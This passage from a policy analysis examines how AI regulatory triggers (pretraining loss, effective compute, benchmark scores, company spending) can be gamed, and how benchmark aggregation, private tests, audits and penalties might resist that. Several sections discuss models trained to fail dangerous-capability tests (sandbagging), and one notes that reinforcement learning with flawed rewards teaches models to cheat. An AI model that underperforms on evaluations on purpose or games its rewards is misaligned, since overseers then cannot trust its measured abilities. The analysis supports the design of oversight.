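| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that forbade losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. With the same illustrative exponent and floors of 0.5 and 0.6, the fall in loss from GPT-4o to o3 represents only 5% to 7% more effective compute, while the capability score rose by 22 points. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

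AI capabilities grew unusually fast while OpenAI's pretraining loss stayed almost flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

Pretraining research can continue while loss stays flat. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. A company that reaches a similar loss with less compute can use the compute it saves for post-training. A limit on pretraining loss would not detect the efficiency gain or any extra post-training.

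Loss has since become more informative. According to Pachocki, OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply in 2026, mostly because of long-term research and investment in computing. If companies now depend on better pretraining for their largest advances, a loss limit would restrain them more than it would have in 2024. But it would also encourage them to rely on post-training again. Microsoft AI (2026) designed its reinforcement learning to produce steady gains over many thousands of steps, so the gains from post-training do not appear to run out quickly.

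Kaplan worries that this shift could make AI less safe. Companies might build smaller pretrained models and rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A limit could therefore increase this risk even if every company reported its loss honestly.

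Pachocki sees post-training mainly as a way to bring out abilities that pretraining has already created. If he is right, a loss limit would still cap what a model could eventually do. But the cap could be far above what the model can do when it finishes pretraining, as o3's score suggests. A safety limit needs an upper bound on capabilities, and Kaplan says that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

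### Storing up progress

A company waiting at a limit can also keep improving its pretraining methods without using them in a large model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) repeats Anthropic's warning that laboratories could use the wait to find better ways to train. Larsen calls the gap between what companies can train and what they have trained "algorithmic overhang".

Suppose a limit holds a company at a loss of 0.76 for two years, and its methods become three times as efficient each year. It could then train a model with nine times as much effective compute on the same chips. With an exponent of 0.1 and a floor between 0.5 and 0.6, the new model's loss would be between 0.71 and 0.73. If the compute available for training also tripled each year, effective compute would be 81 times higher and the loss would be between 0.67 and 0.70. The company could go straight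 from the old limit to the range in which Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities, without having tested any models in between.

Anthropic's recent pause has the same weakness on a smaller scale. In November 2026 the company postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research has continued, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects this research to make up for some, but not all, of the delay.

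A company can hold back computing power as well as new methods. In *Preliminary analysis of capping pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen considers a company that uses every new method but makes each training run smaller to stay within the limit. It could train a much stronger model at any time by returning to full-sized runs. Larsen thinks this creates as much total overhang as holding back methods. A regulator that looked only at loss would see no change in either case.

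Larsen still supports the proposal, though he accepts that it may be incomplete and open to gaming. He would favour it much more strongly if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods, for example by moving computing away from research. He thinks almost any temporary limit creates some overhang, and that avoiding it entirely would take something as extreme as permanently destroying part of the world's AI chips. The overhang might also grow more slowly than the example implies, because once AI systems do much of the research, holding back the next model also holds back the methods it would have helped to discover.

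## Which metric designs resist manipulation?

A developer can evade any of these measures, but economic research on manipulable measures supports the general principle that a measure resists manipulation when changing it requires the developer to give up something it wants to keep. For example, training with fewer operations usually results in a weaker model, but a developer may lose nothing if its model gives eight extra wrong answers on a private test.

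### Rewarding low scores

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs in which an employer can measure only some of the work. One example is a teacher whose pay depends on students' test results. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a bonus for good results may lead the teacher to neglect what the tests don't measure.

Suppose the tests measure basic skills without error, and the teacher would do some other teaching even without a bonus. The best bonus for each unit of measured teaching is then:

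bonus = value of basic skills − (displacement × value of other skills)

Displacement is the amount of other teaching that the teacher gives up for each extra unit of basic-skills teaching. Suppose displacement is 0.5 and an extra unit of basic-skills teaching is worth 3. If an extra unit of other teaching is worth 2, the best bonus is 3 − (0.5 × 2) = 2. If it is worth 6, the best bonus is zero. If it is worth 8, the best bonus is −1, so the school should pay more for worse results.

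An AI trigger also rewards low results, because a developer with a low figure avoids regulatory duties. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that this kind of reward fails if people can always lower their measured performance without losing anything. A teacher rewarded for bad test results could collect the reward without doing any more of the teaching that the test doesn't measure. It can then be best to pay a fixed wage and ignore the test, however accurate it is. Similarly, a regulator that exempts models with low scores wants to encourage safer models, but if a developer can lower its score without losing anything, the exemption encourages only low scores.

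### How much weight should a regulator give a score?

A regulator doesn't have to ignore every measure that developers can move, but it should probably rely on such a measure less than the data seem to justify. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, consider an organisation that wants to base a decision on someone's true quality but sees only a score:

score = true quality + (weight × gaming ability)

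The weight is how strongly the decision depends on the score. A higher weight gives people more reason to manipulate their scores, and people with more gaming ability change theirs more. In this model everyone wants a high score, but developers facing a trigger want a low one. That difference would turn the plus sign into a minus but leave the figures below unchanged.

The organisation can't tell whether an unusual score reflects quality or gaming, because people differ in their ability to game it. If everyone had the same gaming ability, the organisation could subtract the manipulation. The table gives the results for four ways of using the score, assuming that quality and gaming ability are unrelated and vary equally between people, and that the organisation corrects for the average amount of manipulation.

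| Approach | Weight | Share of variation in scores that reflects quality | Average squared error of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Assume that nobody manipulates it | 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Re-estimate until the weight fits the resulting data | 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| Choose the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |

Trusting the score completely is no better here than ignoring it. The best weight is 0.59, but it would fall to 0.42 if manipulation became twice as effective. Once people have responded to a weight of 0.59, their scores are informative enough to justify 0.74, so the organisation will want to raise the weight, which would bring back the manipulation. It therefore has to commit to 0.59 in advance, as a legislature can by writing the weight into law.

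Frankel and Kartik describe their model as deliberately stylised, so it supports the direction of their advice more than the numbers. A threshold goes against that advice, because a tiny change in the figure near the line decides whether the full duties apply. A regulator could flatten the rule by phasing duties in, for example with a short outside test after a twofold increase in effective compute and a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold one. It could also select models for assessment at random, with a probability that rises with the reported increase. A developer would then gain little by hiding a small amount of growth. Frankel and Kartik cite work by Braverman and Garg that also favours some randomness in yes-or-no decisions.

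A companion paper, *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), found that showing people's actions to more observers can make those actions less informative to the existing observers. Benchmark scores may be an exception. Customers reward high scores and a regulatory trigger penalises them, so publishing the official score gives a developer reasons both to raise it and to lower it.

### A fixed reference curve

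A regulator that uses effective compute could publish the reference curve before anyone trains the models it will apply to. Developers then couldn't pick a favourable curve after seeing their results, or retune the older method between two assessments so that growth looks smaller.

Publishing only the fitted line would leave much of the calculation unspecified. Costa treats a benchmark score as depending on the model, the test version, the prompts, the compute allowed per answer, the scoring method and the date. In research that Costa cites, the same answers received different scores when a different AI model judged them. The regulator would therefore have to fix all of these factors except the model and the date.

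Holding the curve fixed does not prevent a new model from deliberately failing the test. It also preserves any mistake in the curve, and the regulator must eventually replace the test anyway as models improve. Costa compared the time horizons of seven AI systems on two versions of METR's test. In the fitted relationship, a fourfold increase on the old version corresponded to a 5.3-fold increase on the new one (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 6.9). A trigger that stayed at fourfold after such a change would be easier to set off, while a change in the other direction would let developers' models improve more before an assessment was required.

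The remedy is to run both versions on the same models for a while, but seven models are too few. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference in slope would take roughly 23 to 31 models. Few developers have that many suitable models, so a regulator would probably need several companies to cooperate.

### Private questions

An outside body could write the test questions and keep them secret, which would stop developers from training on them to raise or lower the score. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors choose their own measures instead of only checking those the company has selected, and protect their criteria against gaming.

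Even when the test questions are secret, a developer that expects them to cover virology can train its model to do badly on virology in general. If the evaluator sends questions to a model running on the developer's computers, the developer can also record them. The evaluator would then have to use each question only once or test the model on computers that the developer can't observe. With 200 questions per assessment and five developers assessed twice a year, using each question once would take 2,000 new questions a year, and writing hard ones requires experts, who are scarce.

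However, single use lets the body publish each set of questions afterward, so anyone can try them on the version that the company sells. This restores some of the reputational pressure that secret tests remove.

### A required standard of elicitation

Private questions are of little use if the evaluator gives the model a poor prompt and no time to reason. A rule could list the techniques that every test must include, such as step-by-step reasoning, tools and fine-tuning. That would prevent the simplest kind of weak testing, but developers could still put little effort into each technique, and the list would soon be outdated. A relative standard might last longer. It would require a company to try at least as hard on the official test as it did to get the results it advertises.

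The evaluator could also test the model with several amounts of computing per answer. Suppose a model scores 60% with a limit of 1,000 tokens, 70% with 10,000 and 78% with 100,000. Its score is still rising, so the 60% figure understates what it can do. Costa points out that testing at a single fixed budget can understate what some systems can do or rank them in the wrong order. As an example of better practice, Costa cites an evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that used unpublished tasks, controlled the software around the models and their token budgets, and reported the cost.

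Better prompting may not help if the developer has trained the model to fail. Further training by the evaluator might recover the hidden ability, but if it doesn't, the evaluator still can't be sure that the ability is absent. Thorough elicitation also takes a lot of work. Requiring it in the preliminary tests, where Anthropic's 2025 policy set no comparable standard, would cancel much of the work saved by having a preliminary stage.

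### Testing the model in use

Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena that differed from the one it released. An evaluator could check for such a substitution by buying access like any other customer and repeating the official test at an unannounced time. A lower score would be a reason to investigate, though it might only mean that the developer had added new refusals or moved customers to a cheaper version.

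This check comes too late for a duty that should apply before release, and it doesn't work for models without customers, which evaluators could test only with access inside the company. Even then, the result may not stay valid for long, because developers often update their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind every finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when one of its assumptions no longer holds. For a trigger, that could mean an automatic retest after any large update.

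### Figures that cannot quietly change

Suppose a developer measures a new model five times and finds that its effective compute has grown by factors of 5.2, 4.6, 4.4, 4.1 and 3.8. If it can choose which result to report, it will report 3.8 and avoid a trigger set at fourfold growth. A rule could require the developer to use the first recorded figure unless it explains in writing why a lower one is more accurate. The developer would have to register each test before running it, because otherwise it could avoid recording results it disliked.

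Under a growth trigger, a developer can hide growth by lowering the new model's figure or by raising the figure for the last-assessed model. A rule against lowering figures would prevent only the first, so developers should have to explain both kinds of revision.

Honest developers would also have to justify genuine corrections. A developer might delay measuring a model for fear that a high figure would be hard to lower later, so the rule would have to set measurement dates.

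### Combining several benchmarks

Growth is harder to hide across several benchmarks than on one, but how much harder depends on how the regulator combines the results. Suppose the trigger is fourfold growth in effective compute, and five benchmarks imply growth by factors of 6.0, 5.2, 5.0, 4.8 and 4.5. The developer then makes the model do badly on the two benchmarks with the largest increases, so that both imply a factor of 1, or no growth.

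| How the regulator combines the results | Honest result | After manipulating two benchmarks | Does the trigger still apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.1 | 3.26 | No |
| Geometric mean | 5.1 | 2.55 | No |
| Median | 5.0 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Second-highest | 5.2 | 4.8 | Yes |
| Maximum | 6.0 | 5.0 | Yes |

The geometric mean gives the worst protection here, even though it is the natural average for multiples of compute. If the developer cut only the 6.0 to 1, the geometric mean would fall to 3.5 and the arithmetic mean to 4.1.

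The median withstands large changes on two of the five benchmarks, but a developer can bring it below the fourfold threshold with small changes on three. Suppose the last-assessed model scored 50% on all five and each tenfold increase in compute quadruples the odds of a correct answer. The developer can bring the three lowest increases just under fourfold by lowering those scores by about 1.5, 2.3 and 2.8 percentage points. Cutting an increase from 6.0 to 1 requires lowering a score from 75% to 50%, which an evaluator is much more likely to notice. To keep the maximum below fourfold, the developer has to lower all five scores, by between 1.5 and 4.9 points each in this example.

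The maximum produces more false alarms because a single mistaken result can set it off. Suppose a model's true growth is below fourfold, but each of the five benchmarks has a 10% chance of wrongly showing more than fourfold growth. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one benchmark is wrong is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. The chance that three or more are wrong, which would set off the median, is only 0.9%. The two chances would be closer if the errors tended to occur together. Even without measurement error, a model that has improved greatly in one harmless skill could set off the maximum.

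The second-highest result is a reasonable compromise. A developer has to keep four of the five increases below fourfold to avoid triggering it, and the chance of a false alarm in this example is 8%. The right choice depends on what the trigger sets off. If a false alarm leads to another test, it does relatively little harm, so the maximum may be acceptable. Under a growth cap, where a false alarm would stop a training run, the median is easier to defend.

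### Either measure, or both?

The same reasoning applies when a trigger combines different kinds of measure. If duties apply when a model crosses either a FLOP threshold or a capability threshold, a developer has to get below both to escape them, whereas getting below one is enough if the trigger requires both.

Suppose a developer has a 30% chance of understating its compute without being caught and a 60% chance of understating its model's capability without being caught, and that the two are independent. It escapes an either/or trigger with a probability of 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%, and a trigger that requires both with a probability of 1 − (0.7 × 0.4) = 72%. But the either/or trigger also catches more harmless models. If 5% of harmless models cross the FLOP threshold and 10% independently cross the capability threshold, an either/or trigger catches 14.5% of them and a trigger that requires both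 catches 0.5%.

Casper and colleagues recommend separate triggers for cost and compute, partly because each can make up for errors or fraud in the other. For example, a developer that buys another company's model outputs may not know how much compute was used to generate them, but it has an invoice showing what it paid. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing training compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users to catch the most widely used ones.

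New York's heaviest duties apply only to developers that meet both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law-firm alert, defines a "large frontier developer" as one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. This spares companies that may not be able to afford the duties, but it also exempts a well-funded lab with little revenue, however capable its models are.

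An either/or trigger still misses an efficient model whose developer deliberately lowers its test score. Alder's model stayed under the FLOP threshold honestly, and if Alder then kept its test score down, neither condition would apply. The capability condition also has no effect unless someone tests models below the FLOP threshold. Nobody can thoroughly test every small model, so a regulator needs some other way to decide whose models to test.

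### Triggers based on the company

One option is to cover companies instead of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose sample wording for a law that would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They also suggest variants based on spending on compute, or on either kind of spending. (Ball later joined the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy.)

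Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the leading companies change more slowly than their models, so legislators would need to update the trigger less often. They also think the usual 10^26 threshold almost certainly did not cover o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming. Under their proposal, OpenAI's duties would not have depended on the size of any one model.

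They also point to dangers that no measurement of a single model would reveal. Thieves could steal a company's training methods, an employee could sabotage its safety systems, or dozens of small models working together could do what a single large one can. They argue that a law that applies only to models with dangerous abilities gives developers a reason not to look for those abilities. A company-based trigger removes that reason, because the company is covered whatever its tests find.

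Spending fits the economic principle fairly well, since a company that cut its research budget would fall behind. But a company could lower its reported spending without cutting research, by relabeling the research as product engineering or moving it to an affiliate. The sample wording covers activity with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broadly capable AI, which leaves room for argument about what counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan say a rule may need to treat closely related companies as one.

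Bommasani and colleagues caution against general company-size thresholds because leading AI companies can have few employees, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. Counting only AI spending would exclude the huge company, but it could still miss a small one that uses efficient methods to build a dangerous model for much less than $1 billion. Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek as evidence that small companies can build influential models.

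A company trigger would therefore work better alongside a model trigger than in place of one. The company trigger could determine whose models get capability tests, including models that are below the FLOP threshold or have no customers. A FLOP threshold could catch large training runs by other developers. An efficient model from a small company would escape both, unless a regulator could designate it individually, as the European Commission can.

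New York has partly moved to a company test. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the 2026 amendment replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with the $500 million revenue test. Revenue is hard to understate because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. But the revenue test applies only to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 operations, so the law still depends on the FLOP count.

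### When does a penalty deter?

Any of these designs can fail if cheating is still worth the risk. The standard economic condition for deterring it is:

probability of detection × penalty > gain from evasion

New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, caps penalties under the RAISE Act at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, with the amount depending on severity. Morrison Foerster reports that the maximums were $10 million and $30 million before the amendment. The table shows the largest gain that each penalty would deter if nothing else discouraged the company. For the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover, it assumes a turnover of €10 billion.

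| Maximum penalty | If detection is certain | If the chance of detection is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| New York, first violation: $1 million | $1 million | $200,000 |
| New York, later violation: $3 million | $3 million | $600,000 |
| New York before the amendment, first violation: $10 million | $10 million | $2 million |
| EU, turnover of €10 billion: €300 million | €300 million | €60 million |

Suppose understating a figure saves a company $2 million in testing and lets it launch a model two weeks earlier, which is worth another $10 million. New York's maximum penalty for a first violation would not deter the company even if detection were certain. With a 20% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $60 million.

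Besides paying a fine, a company caught cheating could lose customers, staff and government contracts, and several false statements might count as several violations. Cheating can also hurt the company even if it goes undetected, for instance if the company has to sell a model with poor public scores. These losses belong with the expected fine on the left-hand side of the condition. Unannounced tests raise the chance of detection, and phasing in duties reduces the gain from evasion. A growth cap increases that gain, so a fine that is adequate for a reporting duty could be much too small for a cap.

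New York, like California, can penalise a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. Under the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), the framework must describe how the company defines and assesses its capability thresholds. If the company commits to a particular standard of elicitation in the framework, the state can enforce it. But the company writes the framework, so it can reduce its risk of a penalty by committing to less.

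### What auditors would need to see

The chance of detecting manipulation depends mainly on what outsiders can examine. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to a model's internals, the training process, records of how the company used its chips, governance records and staff. Auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. To keep auditors independent, companies should not be able to shop around for a lenient auditor, and auditors should disclose their financial ties to the companies.

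An auditor checking an effective-compute figure would have to be able to repeat the calculation and look for results that the company left out. At a minimum, that would probably require:

- the training compute and test results of every model on the reference curve
- every test run on the new model, including those the company discarded, with prompts and token limits
- saved copies of the model from different stages of training
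- permission to run new tests and to train the model further
- chip records for comparison with the reported FLOP

The saved copies could be especially useful. If they showed that a model's score on the official test fell suddenly late in training while its other abilities kept improving, the company would have to explain what it had changed.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. They recommend the first, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach the second soon, which would give auditors more private information and let them rely less on the company's word. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and they say that neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Today, audits can therefore make manipulation riskier, but they can't prove that a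 company reported a figure honestly.

### Comparing the measures

Bommasani and colleagues propose judging a threshold by how early the figure is available, how easy it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. They also think the threshold should fit the rule's purpose, so no single measure will suit every duty.

In the table, E marks a rating that rests mainly on evidence, including documented facts about how a measure works, and A marks one that rests mainly on argument. Most ratings for ease of manipulation are marked A because there is no public record of a developer trying to lower a figure to avoid an AI rule. The evidence about closeness to risk is mostly about what models can do, and for every measure it is uncertain how far those capabilities lead to actual harm.

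| Measure | Ease of manipulation | Outside verification | Early availability | Closeness to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical FLOP | Hard to lower by using less compute without losing capability (E); easier by reclassifying operations (A) | Fair, but estimates rely largely on the developer's records (E) | Before training (E) | Weak; misses better methods and much post-training progress (E) |
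| Effective compute by benchmark | Easy for one step, harder to keep up over several models (A) | Poor unless the test and the reference curve are public (E) | Mostly after training (E) | Moderate; varies greatly with the benchmark (E) |
| Effective compute by loss | Moderate (A) | Poor; outsiders rarely have the pretrained model or common test data (E) | During pretraining (E) | Weak for models with extensive post-training (E) |
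| Direct benchmark scores | About as easy as effective compute by benchmark, but with no curve to dispute (A) | Good for released models and public tests, poor for internal models (E) | Mostly after training (E) | Moderate; varies with the benchmark (E) |
| Combined trigger: FLOP or benchmark score | Harder than either alone (A) | Mixed; each part keeps its own weaknesses (A) | Before training for FLOP, after it for the score (E) | Better than FLOP alone if someone tests the smaller models (A) |
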